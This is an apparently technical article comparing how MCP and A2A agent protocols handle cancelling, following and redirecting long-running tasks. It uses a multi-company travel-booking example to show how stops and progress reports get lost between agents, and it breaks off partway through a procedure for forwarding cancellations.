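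Cancelling 250 active tasks takes at least three list requests and 250 cancel requests. The client can send the cancel requests in parallel, but some tasks will still run longer than others. Ideally the client would first cancel tasks that are about to spend money, but the list has no field that identifies them.

The second listing is necessary because tasks change while the client is reading the first. The server puts the most recently updated tasks at the top. If the client is on page two and a task on page three changes state, the task moves to the top of the list, which the client has already read, so the client misses it. The client can shorten the second listing by asking `ListTasks` for only the tasks whose status has changed since a given time.

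`ListTasks` can also filter by state, but only by one at a time. A client that asks for the working tasks and then for the submitted ones will miss a task that starts work between the two requests. It is safer to list tasks in every state and ignore those that have ended.

An A2A client can also list its tasks to recover a lost task ID. If the travel agent's harness crashes and restarts with no record of the hotel task, it can list its tasks at company C and cancel the right one. A2A can keep the list request that the MCP extension dropped because A2A servers must authenticate every request and return only the tasks the client is allowed to see.

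The context ID can't replace that check. The Strands Agents documentation warns that a caller who knows another caller's context ID can attach to that conversation, so a service with several customers must verify identities separately.

Clients can't always list tasks. According to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, version 0.3 offered listing over A2A's other two message formats but not over JSON-RPC. In version 0.3, `CancelTask` was also named `tasks/cancel`, as it is in MCP. Servers must treat a request that doesn't name a version as 0.3, so `ListTasks` and `CancelTask` could both fail for a client that omits the version header. Datalite's *A2A Agent Task* describes a client that supports `CancelTask` from the start but chooses to treat listing as an optional source of evidence about tasks whose IDs it doesn't know.

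Even a complete list of tasks covers only one hop. MuleSoft, whose software can route requests between agents, says each server creates its own task and context IDs, so a context ID from company B can't be used to list tasks at company C.

### How the two protocols compare

The MCP column below describes tasks under the 2026 extension, not ordinary calls:

| | MCP | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cancel | a client with permission to access the task | a client that the server has authenticated and authorised |
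| What the reply means | the server received the request | the task's state at that moment, or an error |
| Is a cancelled final state promised? | no | no |
| How the client learns the final state | by asking with `tasks/get` | from the reply if the task has already ended, otherwise with `GetTask` or through streaming or push updates |

Both protocols leave the details of permission to the server. For example, Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* lists `agents:run` as the permission needed to cancel on deployments that limit what each caller may do. If that permission also lets its holder start agents, as the name suggests, a company couldn't let its security staff stop agents without also letting them start some. A separate permission for cancelling would be safer.

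A2A's reply is more useful than MCP's when the agent's developer has written `cancel` carefully, because the client can learn in a single exchange that the work has ended or that the request came too late. If `cancel` is written carelessly, the reply is more misleading than MCP's empty acknowledgement, which contains no claim about the work, because `CANCELED` looks like confirmation that the work has stopped. A cautious harness should attribute the `CANCELED` status to the other agent and check separately for outside effects.

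In MCP software, too, a tool can keep working after its call is cancelled. Prefect, which publishes the FastMCP kit, documents a fault in the kit's TypeScript version, in the component meant to stop a tool's work on cancellation. The component listens for the `notifications/cancelled` message, but clients using the 2026 revision of MCP over HTTP cancel by closing the stream. The client correctly registers the call as cancelled, but the tool keeps running on the server until it finishes.

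## Progress reports and what they let a person see

The assistant can tell the person what the agents have bought or are about to buy only if the travel agent reports it. The travel agent depends on the booking agent's reports. MCP and A2A both define ways to deliver such reports but leave most of the content to the sender.

### Progress notifications in MCP

Suppose the booking agent looks for rooms by calling a hotel-search tool over MCP. If its harness wants updates, it attaches a progress token to the call. The token is a string or whole number that no other active request uses. Under Model Context Protocol's rules on progress, the server may then send notifications that carry the same token:

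```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/progress",
  "params": {
    "progressToken": "search-3",
    "progress": 4,
    "total": 9,
    "message": "Checked 4 of 9 hotels"
  }
}
```

The total and the message are optional. The `progress` value must rise with every notification, even when the total is unknown. This suits a progress bar, but it hides setbacks. If the tool has checked four hotels and has to start again with different dates, its next value must still be higher than four. The rules don't define a unit, so a server could comply by counting the seconds since the call began.

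A server may also ignore the token and send no progress reports. The client gets no acknowledgment of the token, so if no reports arrive, it can't tell whether the server doesn't send them or has made no progress.

These notifications travel on the response stream of the call they describe, according to the list of changes for the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Over HTTP, a client cancels a call by closing that stream, so it also stops receiving progress reports. The client therefore won't learn from them if the tool keeps running, as in the FastMCP fault.

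The July revision also removed `ping`, a request used to check whether the other side still responds. Log messages remain for now, but a server may send them only when the client asks for them in its request, and Model Context Protocol's index of proposals lists a finalized proposal that deprecates logging.

### Following a task in MCP

Progress reports matter most for work that takes many minutes, which a server is likely to run as a task. However, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* page rules out progress notifications for tasks, so the client has to call `tasks/get` at intervals. The reply contains the status, the time of the last update and, if the server chooses, a suggested polling interval and a status message. The message is free text, such as "Checked 4 of 9 hotels", which the client may show to the user or pass to the model. To draw a progress bar, the client would have to extract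 the numbers from that text.

A client can also subscribe to tasks by sending a `subscriptions/listen` request with their IDs. The server replies with the IDs it has agreed to report on, which may be fewer. Each notification contains the whole task, including the result once there is one, so the client doesn't need to poll. Servers don't have to offer subscriptions, and polling is the default. Developers should check the notification method's name, which is `notifications/tasks/status` in Model Context Protocol's overview of tasks but `notifications/tasks` in the specification.

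A reply to `tasks/get` shows that the server can read the task's record. If a separate worker runs the search and crashes, the record can stay at `working`, possibly even after the task's lifetime has passed. With the one-hour lifetime and five-second polling interval in the specification's worked example, a client could read `working` 720 times for a search that crashed in its first second. The time of the last update would help if it changed only when the work advanced, but the specification doesn't define what counts as an update.

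The new Events extension, which the index of proposals lists as final and dates 5 October 2026, probably doesn't change any of this. Model Context Protocol's list of extensions describes it as "subscriptions to events in upstream systems", which would cover, for example, a new e-mail arriving in a mailbox. The working group in charge of both Events and Tasks keeps them as separate specifications, and its charter states that one agent supervising another depends on Tasks and on notices that a task has completed. The company that runs the hotel search could perhaps define an event for a confirmed booking, but that would report only the outcome and reveal nothing more about the twenty minutes before it.

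### Following a task in A2A

An A2A client can follow a task in three ways:

| | How updates arrive | What it requires | What the client can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | the client calls `GetTask` at intervals | nothing beyond the basic protocol | messages that the agent replaces between two calls |
| Streaming | the agent sends events over an open connection | streaming support, declared on the agent's card | messages sent while the connection is down |
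| Push notifications | the agent sends a web request to an address the client has registered | push support, declared on the card, and an address the agent can reach | updates the agent has given up trying to deliver |

Support varies between agents. A sample card published by the Agentic AI Foundation, for example, declares streaming but no push notifications.

A stream opens with the whole task. The agent can then send status updates, which give the task's state and sometimes a message, and artifact updates, which contain all or part of an output, such as the first five hotels on a shortlist. It must send events in the order it generated them. If several clients are watching the same task, each must receive the same events, so an employee at company B could watch the booking on a dashboard while the travel agent also follows it.

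Artifact updates usually give the client better evidence than status updates, because the client can inspect the output. The A2A specification requires streaming agents to give "immediate feedback on progress and intermediate results", but it also allows a stream with no updates between the opening task and the end. According to the documentation for Clix, a company whose agents can be reached over A2A, its built-in skills send only status updates.

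A client that polls gets the task's current state and the time the agent recorded it. It can also ask for earlier messages, but the agent decides which ones to keep. `ListTasks` omits artifacts by default, so a dashboard built on it has to request them explicitly to show, for example, a receipt attached to a cancelled booking.

Push notifications suit work that lasts for hours, since neither side has to hold a connection open. The agent must try to deliver each update at least once, may retry after a failure, and may give up after several failures in a row. If company B's server is down for an hour, the booking agent may have given up by the time the server comes back, so the travel agent should poll all its open tasks after an outage. The travel agent also has to expect duplicate notifications, or it could count one 480-euro charge as two. The client must check that each notification concerns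 a task it expects, and should verify who sent it. Otherwise, anybody who found the address that receives the notifications could report a booking as complete.

### When the connection drops

Under the July revision, losing the connection cancels an ordinary MCP call, but an A2A task keeps running because the A2A specification does not tie a task's lifetime to any stream. If the travel agent's connection to company C fails, the booking agent keeps looking for rooms and may charge the card while nobody is following its progress.

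To pick up the task again, the travel agent calls `SubscribeToTask` with the task's ID. Agentic Portal lists this as the new name for version 0.3's `tasks/resubscribe`. The first event on the new stream must be the task in its current state, so the travel agent doesn't miss an update between checking the task's status and subscribing. If the task ended while the travel agent was disconnected, the call returns an error, and the travel agent can get the outcome with `GetTask`.

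A client that reconnects gets the current state but may not get the messages it missed. Under A2A's 2025 streaming guide, each server could choose whether to resend events from the gap, and version 1.0 still doesn't guarantee that the client will get them all. After ten minutes offline, the travel agent might learn that the booking is at `WORKING` but not that the booking agent has switched to a more expensive hotel.

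Some products depart from these rules. Clix's `SubscribeToTask` returns one status update and closes the stream, and the documentation warns developers not to use it to resume a live stream. KubeMQ's *Streaming Task Pipeline* describes a gateway, a program that relays messages between agents. There, the client cancels a task by disconnecting, so a network fault could look the same as a decision to stop.

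Corti, whose agents also use A2A, closes the stream whenever a task pauses for input or authorisation. If the booking agent worked this way, it could resume and charge the card as soon as the cardholder approved the payment, but the travel agent would receive no updates until it subscribed again or polled. A closed stream therefore doesn't prove that a task has ended, and a client should call `GetTask` to check.

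### One update on its way to the person

At 14:05, the booking agent at company C finds a hotel that will hold a room for 20 minutes. When the hold runs out, the agent will charge 480 euros, and the hotel won't refund it. The agent sends this event to the travel agent:

```json
{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "booking-7c21",
    "contextId": "trip-58",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING",
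      "timestamp": "2026-10-07T14:05:00Z",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "m-9",
        "taskId": "booking-7c21",
        "contextId": "trip-58",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [{
          "text": "Room held for 20 minutes, then charging 480 euros, non-refundable."
        }]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The person has 20 minutes to prevent a payment they can't get back, provided the message reaches them. It can lose detail at each of these steps:

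1. **Company C writes the update.** The code around the booking agent decides what to publish. If it publishes only changes of state, the task simply stays at `WORKING` and the message above never exists.
2. **Company B receives it.** Over a stream, the update should arrive at once. If the travel agent polls every 30 seconds, it gets the update unless a newer message has replaced it.
3. **Company B turns it into an update on its own task.** The assistant has no access to the booking agent's task, so the travel agent's harness has to work out which trip `booking-7c21` belongs to, choose one state for the whole trip and write a new message. It might copy the text or ask the model for a summary. "Hotel found, payment to follow" would be an accurate summary, but it leaves out the deadline and the refund terms.
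4. **Company A shows it to the person.** The assistant's model may shorten the message again. If the person has closed the app, they see nothing unless the app sends an alert.

Software bugs can also remove details from progress reports. Agno's *A2A stream client keeps Task-level metadata on status updates* (August 2026) announced a fix for a client that had been losing the metadata attached to a task. If company C had put the price and deadline in that metadata, the travel agent might never have seen them. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* lists a fix for events that went missing when an agent sent several in quick succession.

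The table shows what the person would see in two cases, assuming the travel agent has already bought the flights:

| | Company B passes on the details | Company B reports only "working" |
|---|---|---|
| Company C's task | `WORKING`, room held for 20 minutes, then 480 euros, non-refundable | the same |
| Company B's task | `WORKING`, flights bought, plus the hotel's price, deadline and refund terms | `WORKING` |
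| The person's screen | "Your flights are booked. A non-refundable hotel will cost 480 euros. You have 18 minutes to stop the payment." | "I'm still working on your trip." |
| What the person can decide | whether to stop before the charge | whether to stop without knowing what it would save |

In the second case, the assistant's model might also fill the gap from the original request and write "I'm comparing hotels in Lisbon." That is plausible but still a guess, because company B has reported nothing about hotels. A cautious harness would show company B's last reported status and the time of that report next to anything the model writes, for example "Travel agent: working, last update 14:02".

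Choosing a single state for the trip is also difficult. Suppose the booking agent pauses for the cardholder's approval while the travel agent is still changing the seats. If company B reports the pause, the whole trip appears to be waiting. If it reports `WORKING`, the cardholder may not learn that the hotel booking needs their approval. *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows* describes the same choice for gateways, which can forward each pause as it arrives or merge pauses from several agents into one question. Merging interrupts the person less often, but the first agent to pause may have to wait while the gateway collects the other pauses.

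A status can also change when it passes from one protocol to another. For example, the assistant might reach the travel agent over MCP, and the booking agent's A2A task might end as `FAILED` because Lisbon is full. The travel agent's own task could still end as `completed`, because MCP treats an ordinary tool error as a result.

Delays also add up along the chain. If the assistant and the travel agent each poll every 30 seconds, an update can take almost a minute to reach company A. That is fast enough for a 20-minute hold, but not if the booking agent charges the card two seconds after sending its update. If a person should be able to refuse a payment, the booking agent needs to pause and ask before charging the card, because a progress report may not reach them in time.

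Companies could reduce the loss by agreeing on fixed fields for the money spent, the payments pending and the cost of backing out. A2A allows this through extensions, which can define the structure of a task's metadata. An agent can list an extension on its card and mark it as required, which obliges clients to understand it. The specification has no equivalent flag for clients to require the fields from an agent, so the assistant's developer would have to choose a travel agent that offers them. The travel agent would also need a booking agent that supplies them, or its own fields for the hotel would be empty.

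### What a report can establish

A status report is the server's own account of its work. When the booking agent reports `WORKING` at 14:05, the travel agent can infer that some program at company C was able to send a message then, but not that the booking is advancing, because a harness could send the same line from a timer while its model hangs. Over MCP, such reports could prolong a stuck call if the client restarts its timeout whenever one arrives.

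A report can also be wrong by accident. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a harness that reported a running command as aborted when it had only stopped waiting for the command to finish. Company B could make the same mistake by reporting the hotel as cancelled when it has only stopped following the booking agent's task.

Silence is also hard to interpret. If no updates arrive from the booking agent, it may be waiting for a slow website, it may have crashed, or someone may have switched it off on purpose. It may also be working normally without sending updates, or its updates may be getting lost. Chapman (2026), in *Offline Delivery and Reachability for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, points out that protocols between agents assume the other side is always reachable, although devices sleep and some operators shut agents down outside business hours. Chapman's draft, submitted to the Internet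 Engineering Task Force, proposes an explicit signal that an agent is asleep. That would remove one source of doubt, but a crashed agent can't send a signal, and the task force has not adopted the draft as a standard.

The travel agent can narrow the possibilities by calling `GetTask`. If it gets no answer, the fault is in the network or at company C's server, and the booking agent may still be running behind it. If the answer has a recent timestamp, something has updated the task lately. An old timestamp doesn't show whether the agent is slow or dead, because either could have last recorded `WORKING` an hour ago.

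For anything that costs money, the person or their assistant needs evidence they can check outside the chain of reports. They can ask the hotel about a reservation number, and the card statement shows whether the bank took the 480 euros. A missing receipt is weaker evidence that no payment was made, because the bank may have accepted the charge seconds before the booking agent crashed.

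## Sending new instructions to a running task

Sometimes a person wants to change a task while it is running. Suppose the three companies are now arranging a trip to Rome. The travel agent at company B has already handed the hotel booking to the booking agent at company C when the person writes "Make it Milan". MCP has no message for sending this change to a running tool. A2A has one, but the agent that receives it doesn't have to act on it.

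### MCP carries answers, not new instructions

If company C offers its booking agent as an MCP tool, the city is one of the arguments of the call. The travel agent's harness sends the arguments when it calls the tool and can't change them afterwards. To get a room in Milan, it has to cancel the call and make another.

Model Context Protocol's extension for long-running tasks defines the `tasks/update` request only for answering questions that the server has asked, not for sending new instructions. When a task needs something from the client, the server sets the task's status to `input_required` and lists its questions, each under its own key, such as `room-choice`. The client sends back the task ID and its answers under the same keys. If it answers only some of the questions, the server may accept those and leave the task at `input_required` until the rest arrive.

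A developer could try to send "Milan" anyway, under a key the server never issued. The server should ignore an answer with an unknown key, but it sends an empty result to acknowledge an update. The harness would therefore probably get the same reply for an ignored instruction as for an accepted answer, and the booking in Rome would go ahead.

A question from the server can still give the person a chance to change the request. If the tool asks "Pay 480 euros for this room in Rome?" before charging the card, the client can decline and call the tool again for Milan. But only the tool's developer can add that question. The developer could also offer a second tool, such as `change_booking`, that takes a booking reference and a new city. MCP doesn't define such a tool, so each company's version would work differently.

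### A2A messages that name an existing task

In A2A, the client changes running work with `SendMessage`, the same request that started it, and includes the ID of the existing task:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 21,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "messageId": "m-14",
      "taskId": "hotel-rome-3",
      "contextId": "trip-71",
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "parts": [{
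        "text": "Book a room in Milan, not Rome. Same dates and budget."
      }]
    },
    "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true }
  }
}
```

Under version 1.0 of the A2A specification, the outcome depends on the state of the task when the message arrives:

| State of the task | What happens to the message |
|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` or `WORKING` | The agent may accept it |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | The agent has asked for input, and a message on the same task is the normal way to reply |
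| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | The agent may accept it, but somebody may still approve the original request |
| Any terminal state | The agent returns `UnsupportedOperationError` |

Clients may send messages to continue or refine a task, and under the specification an agent "may accept" them while the task is working. The specification doesn't require the agent to read a message before its next step, follow it or report that it has done so. `SendMessage` has no specific error for an agent that takes no instructions while it works, though a careful developer would return the general `UnsupportedOperationError`. A client also can't find out in advance whether an agent takes instructions during a task, because the agent's card has no field for this.

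The reply to the message doesn't show whether the booking agent has switched to Milan. According to the A2A Project, an agent that has created a task answers further messages with task objects, so the travel agent will probably get back a task at `WORKING` even if the booking agent hasn't looked at the message. The example sets `returnImmediately`. Without it, the reply might arrive only after the booking agent had paid for the room in Rome. An output that reflects the change, such as a shortlist of hotels in Milan, would be better evidence.

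The client must also include the task ID in its message. If it sends only the context ID, it starts a new task in the same conversation. The A2A Project's guide presents this as a way to run follow-up work in parallel. In its example, a client books a flight to Helsinki and then opens separate tasks for a hotel and a snowmobile trip. But if the client wanted to change the city of a running search from Rome to Milan, both searches would run. The client can leave out the context ID, because the agent must infer the context from the task.

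A task that is waiting for input is easier to redirect. If the booking agent asks which of two hotels in Rome to book, the message format allows the travel agent to reply "Neither, we need Milan". A task waiting for authorisation is riskier to redirect, because a message to the booking agent doesn't withdraw an approval request that the bank has already sent to the cardholder.

The effect of a new message depends largely on the code that the agent's developer wrote. In the A2A Project's hello-world sample, the `execute` method handles every message. It picks up the existing task if there is one, sets it to `WORKING`, passes the text of the new message to the agent and marks the task `COMPLETED` when the agent answers. In a booking agent built on this pattern, the model would receive "Make it Milan" without the dates or the budget, unless the developer added the earlier messages. The method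 also doesn't check whether an earlier message is still being processed. If the server started a second run alongside the first, both would report on the same task, and whichever finished first would mark it as completed.

### How a harness can take a change while it works

An agent that accepts a change in the middle of a task needs a harness that can interrupt the model's loop. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AgentScope 1.0*, describe how a framework from Alibaba does this, under the name "real-time steering". An interruption has three parts:

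1. **The signal.** The framework uses the cancellation mechanism of asyncio, the part of Python that lets a program work on several jobs at once. Cancelling a job raises an error inside it at the next point where it waits, for example for a model or a website. Code that never waits doesn't receive the signal until it finishes.
2. **The partial output.** The agent can keep an unfinished model response or tool result in its memory, with a note that the user interrupted it. If a tool was delivering its results in pieces, the framework keeps the pieces that arrived and adds a notice that the tool's execution was interrupted.
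3. **The handler.** The framework then calls a function named `handle_interrupt`, in which the developer decides what follows. It can return a quick fixed reply or ask the model to respond to the interruption.

Suppose the booking agent runs on this framework and its search tool has returned five of nine hotels in Rome when the instruction "Make it Milan" arrives. The tool stops, and the agent's memory holds the original request, the five hotels and the notice. If the handler passes the new instruction to the model along with that memory, the model can keep the dates and budget and start a new search. Without the notice, the model might mistake the five hotels for the full list. Experiments would be needed to show how well models adapt to such a change.

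The notice shows that the tool was interrupted, but not whether it had already changed something outside the agent. A search tool that returns results in pieces leaves a useful partial record. A payment tool may return nothing until the bank answers, so an interruption would leave only the notice, whether or not the bank had taken the money. The model could reasonably conclude that the payment had failed and try again. For a tool like this, the handler should look up the charge before the model continues.

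Interrupting an agent may also fail to stop work on another company's server. AgentScope turns each remote MCP tool into a local function that the agent calls like any other, so an interruption may end the local function while the remote work continues. One of the framework's two MCP clients opens a connection for each call and closes it afterwards. On a server that follows MCP's 2025 rules, closing the connection isn't enough to cancel the call, so the search in Rome could continue after the agent has moved on to Milan.

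Some services avoid these problems by refusing changes while the agent is busy. *Send follow-up message*, a page of CustomGPT.ai's API documentation, describes a request that adds a prompt to an existing task, but only if the task isn't processing an earlier message. If an active session has locked the task, the service returns an error. Refusing changes is less flexible than steering, but the client learns immediately that its message had no effect, which A2A doesn't guarantee.

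### Cancelling and starting again

When an agent doesn't accept changes, or the client can't tell whether it has, the client can cancel the task and open a new one. The order of the steps matters:

1. **Cancel** the old task.
2. **Wait** until it reaches a terminal state.
3. **Collect** whatever it produced, including receipts.
4. **Reissue** the request with the new instructions.

A client is most likely to skip the second step, because the person is waiting and the cancel request has already gone out. Here the travel agent opens the task for Milan one second after it tries to cancel the one for Rome:

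| Time | Task for Rome | Task for Milan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The travel agent sends `CancelTask`, and the reply shows `WORKING` | |
| 1 s | The booking agent is still finishing its payment step | The travel agent opens the task |
| 4 s | The bank takes 480 euros | The booking agent is searching |
| 5 s | The task ends as `COMPLETED` | The booking agent is searching |
| 90 s | | The bank takes 450 euros, and the task ends as `COMPLETED` |

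The person now has two rooms for the same nights and has paid 930 euros. Both agents followed the protocol, which allows a cancel request to fail and a client to open any number of tasks. Company C has no reason to reject the second booking, because the two tasks look like separate orders. If the travel agent had waited until the fifth second, it would have found the completed booking in Rome. It could then have asked the hotel for a refund, or asked the person whether staying in Milan was worth paying for both rooms.

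The client should call `GetTask` at intervals to find out when the old task has ended. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* tells clients not to expect further updates about a task after a cancel request if the agent supports cancelling, so one may never come. Even a `CANCELED` status doesn't prove that the work has ended, as the Strands Agents and a2akit examples showed. Where money is involved, the client should also check for a charge before it books again.

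Waiting also has a drawback, because A2A sets no deadline for a cancelled task to end. The client needs its own time limit and a plan for when it passes. It could start the new search in Milan immediately and delay the booking until the old task has ended or a person has approved the risk. If the search turns out to be unnecessary, it does little harm because it has no outside effect.

The protocol determines what the client can collect after a cancellation. An A2A task can keep its artifacts after it is cancelled, so a shortlist or a receipt may still be available. In the MCP extension, a completed task has a field for its result and a failed task has one for its error, but a cancelled task has neither, only an optional status message from the server. If a tool booked something before the cancellation, the client therefore needs another way to find out, such as a separate tool for looking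 up bookings.

To reissue the request in A2A, the client sends a message with the old context ID and no task ID, and lists the cancelled task in the `referenceTaskIds` field. The A2A Project's guide uses the same method to refine finished work. In its example, a client asks for a picture of a sailboat and then asks for the boat to be red, and the agent creates a second task that refers to the first. The agent should use the referenced task to understand the request, so the client doesn't have to repeat every detail. But the old task also contains the instruction to book in Rome, so it is safer to restate the whole request, with the city, dates and budget, and to add that the agent should book nothing more in Rome.

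The new request can itself cause a double booking. If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the client doesn't know whether the task for Milan exists. Sending the message again with the same `messageId` lets the agent recognise the duplicate, but the specification doesn't require the agent to do so. Before resending, the client should use `ListTasks` to look for a new task in the same context.

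### From Rome to Milan across three companies

Suppose that, when the person writes "Make it Milan", the travel agent has paid 210 euros for flights to Rome, and the hotel task at company C is at `WORKING`. The assistant sends the change in a message that names its own task at company B. Company B could handle the message in any of these ways:

| What company B does | Flights | Hotel | States the assistant could see |
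|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the message unread | Rome | Rome | `WORKING`, then `COMPLETED` |
| Changes only its own part of the work | Milan | Rome | `WORKING`, then `COMPLETED` |
| Changes the flights and also cancels and reissues the hotel task | Milan | Milan | `WORKING`, then `COMPLETED` |

The assistant can't tell from its task's state which of these outcomes occurred. It has to see the bookings, and by then the money may be spent. The second outcome is the easiest to miss, because the travel agent has acted on the message and could truthfully reply "Changed to Milan" about the flights. The booking agent learns of the change only if company B passes it on.

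Company B may also need to ask the person something first. If moving the flights costs 90 euros, company B can't tell from "Make it Milan" whether the person will pay it. The travel agent can set its task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and ask, but this doesn't pause the booking agent, which may charge the card for Rome before the person answers. A2A has no operation for pausing a task. Company B can cancel the hotel task before it asks, but it may lose the room if the person decides to keep Rome. Or it can send company C a message asking the booking agent to wait, which the agent may ignore.

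If the assistant had called the travel agent as an MCP tool, it would have had to cancel that call and make a new one for Milan, without a result from the first call showing that 210 euros had already been spent on flights.

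## Carrying a stop or a change from one agent to the next

When the person cancels the Lisbon trip, the assistant at company A can cancel its own task at company B. The hotel booking at company C stops only if company B's software cancels it too, and neither MCP nor A2A requires company B to do that.

### What the specifications require of the agent in the middle

A2A's rules for `CancelTask` cover a single task and don't mention other tasks the server may have opened to do the work. The travel agent is a client of company C, and a client may cancel a task but never has to. Company B could therefore mark its own task `CANCELED` and let the booking agent charge the card without breaking the rules on cancelling.

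MCP comes a little closer. If company B offered its travel agent as an MCP tool, the hotel task at company C would arguably be part of the processing that a server should stop under MCP's rules when a client cancels a call. But the rule is only a recommendation and doesn't mention delegated work. MCP's extension for long-running tasks doesn't require a server to stop even its own work, let alone another agent's.

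A2A probably doesn't require agents to cancel delegated work because it treats each agent as a closed box, so a client couldn't check whether company B had complied. That is a weak reason to omit the requirement, since clients can't check whether an MCP server stops working on a cancelled call either, and a written rule would at least give company A something to cite in a contract or dispute.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for operators deploying agents across organisational boundaries, recommends that interrupting a parent agent should also interrupt its sub-agents. It describes a case in which somebody terminates a supervisor agent but its sub-agents keep running "invisibly and ungoverned", and traces the problem to gaps in how the operator manages agents' identities and lifetimes.

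### The Agent Client Protocol made forwarding optional

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects code editors to AI coding agents. Both sides can send requests. The editor sends the person's prompt, and while the agent works on it, the agent can ask the editor to run a terminal command or get the person's permission. Cancelling the prompt can therefore leave other requests open.

Agent Client Protocol's *Per-request cancellation mechanism*, an early draft, required a program that received a cancellation to cancel the request and all nested activities, including requests it had sent out itself. MCP and A2A have no such requirement. The version that became stable on 29 June 2026 (Agent Client Protocol, 2026) is much weaker. Either side can send a `$/cancel_request` notification with the ID of an outstanding request, but the receiver can ignore it. A receiver that supports the notification can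 choose whether to cancel nested activities.

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) page *Request Cancellation* makes support for cancellation optional because a program that can do only one thing at a time may be unable to react to a notification while it works. The same page describes passing a cancel on to child requests as "explicit implementation behavior, not an automatic or mandatory cascade". The revision history records a December 2025 change to match the Language Server Protocol, an older standard that editors use for features such as code completion. The change makes ACP easier to adopt, but a client can no longer assume that a cancel travels further than one hop.

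The Agent Client Protocol documentation does show how a developer can forward a cancellation. In its example, a person asks an agent to analyse a file, and the agent asks the editor to run a search command and to request permission to read a sensitive file. When the person cancels, the agent sends the editor a `$/cancel_request` for each of those two requests. The agent reports the prompt as cancelled only after the editor has confirmed both with error code -32800. A travel agent that worked in this order would report the trip as cancelled only after the hotel task had ended.

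A cancelled MCP call gets no reply, but in ACP a program that supports the notification must still answer the cancelled request, either with that error or with an ordinary result, which may be partial. The agent in the middle can therefore wait for a reply to every child request it cancels. The reply doesn't prove that the work stopped, but a missing reply is a useful warning.

Version 1 of ACP does require one cascade. When the editor cancels the whole prompt, it must also answer any pending permission request as cancelled, without waiting for the agent to withdraw it. In version 2, the agent withdraws the request instead. The stricter rule makes sense for permission requests because a person could otherwise click "Allow" on a request from a cancelled job.

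### Why the person can't go around company B

The assistant cannot cancel the hotel task directly, although that would be simpler. Only company B has the task's ID and the credentials to use it, so company C would reject a cancel request from the assistant even if company B shared the ID.

To get round this, the three companies could agree that company C will also accept a credential from company A that only allows cancelling. Company B would then have to reveal its suppliers, which a travel business may not want to do, and company C would have to verify credentials from companies it has no contract with. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) presents this last problem, verifying another agent's identity and authority without a shared central issuer, as one that designers of agent security have to solve.

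Direct cancellation would also create a new fault. Suppose the assistant cancelled the hotel task and company B's harness then read its state as `CANCELED`. The travel agent hasn't been told to stop, so its model could reasonably treat this as a failure by the supplier and book a room elsewhere. A direct cancel is safe only if the agent that ordered the work gets the stop first.

### How a stop gets lost

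Even a developer at company B who wants to forward every stop can fail to do so, and the failures happen at different moments.

The travel agent may not have the hotel task's ID. It may still be waiting for the reply because it left A2A's `SendMessage` on its default setting, or it may have kept the ID only in memory and then restarted.

A stop may also reach the wrong copy of an agent. *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*, a forum post by sudokpr, describes a supervisor agent that calls a sub-agent, which calls another. The agents are built with the LangGraph framework, and each is a separate service that runs in several identical copies and talks to the others over HTTP and A2A. A cancel request can reach a copy that isn't doing the work and has no record of the sub-agents called, so any list of them has to be in storage that all the copies share.

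The reply to that post suggested commands to cancel one run, several runs or every running run, along with a setting that cancels a run when the client disconnects. The commands only affect runs on the server that receives them, so a developer would have to call them at each level. Cancelling every running run would also stop other users' work. The disconnect setting could pass a stop down the chain if every service used it and closed its own outgoing connections when cancelled, but a brief network fault near the top would then cancel everything below it.

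A child task can also start after the cancel arrives. Suppose the model decides to delegate the hotel at 0.0 seconds. The cancel reaches company B at 0.1 seconds, when the harness has no child tasks to cancel. At 0.2 seconds, the harness carries out the model's decision and opens a task at company C, so the trip is recorded as stopped while its child task is running.

Experiments with *Airlock*, a system for containing faults in groups of agents, suggest that much of the danger lies in work that hasn't started. When the alarm about a faulty output went off late, 76 of the fault's outside effects could still be prevented across the test workflows, and agents had already issued only one of them. The workflows were scripted, and the alarm concerned bad data rather than a person's order to stop, but the result is a good argument for blocking new work before trying to cancel work already under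 way.

Cancellation can also fail when an agent stops before cancelling the work it delegated. If company B's harness ends its own loop as soon as the cancel arrives, no program is left to send cancel requests to company C. The same happens if an operator forcibly shuts down the travel agent. A2A doesn't tie the hotel task to company B's connection, so the booking agent keeps working. It may then send a notification that the room is booked, which no program will receive.

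A gateway between MCP and A2A can drop a cancellation or cause an unwanted one, because closing a stream counts as a cancellation under MCP but not under A2A. Suppose the assistant calls the travel agent as an MCP tool and the gateway turns the call into an A2A task. If the assistant cancels by closing its stream, the travel agent carries on unless the gateway's developer wrote code to send a `CancelTask` request when that happens. In the other direction, an A2A client that loses its connection should be able to pick the task up again later. If the gateway responds to the lost connection by closing its own MCP stream, it cancels a booking that nobody wanted to cancel.

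A dropped connection can have different effects even within one development kit. Model Context Protocol's C# kit gives a tool's code a cancellation signal. The signal fires when the client disconnects from a server that keeps no sessions, but on a server that keeps them, it is tied to the session's lifetime, so losing one connection doesn't necessarily trigger it.

Finally, the middle agent may reject the cancel request. In January 2026, the developer ryleymao (2026) proposed a fix for Google's ADK because its `cancel` method raised an error, so every attempt to cancel a running task over A2A failed immediately. A travel agent running that code would not pass the cancel on, but company A would at least learn that its request had failed.

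### A procedure for forwarding a stop

A harness in the middle of a chain can guard against most of these failures with five steps:

1. **Record each child before dispatching it.** The harness writes down what it is about to ask, of whom, and for which parent task, in storage that survives a crash. It adds the child's ID when the reply arrives. This prevents orphans that nobody remembers starting.
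2. **Refuse new children once stopped.** The harness marks the parent task as stopping, and every attempt to delegate checks the mark first. This prevents a child from starting behind the stop.
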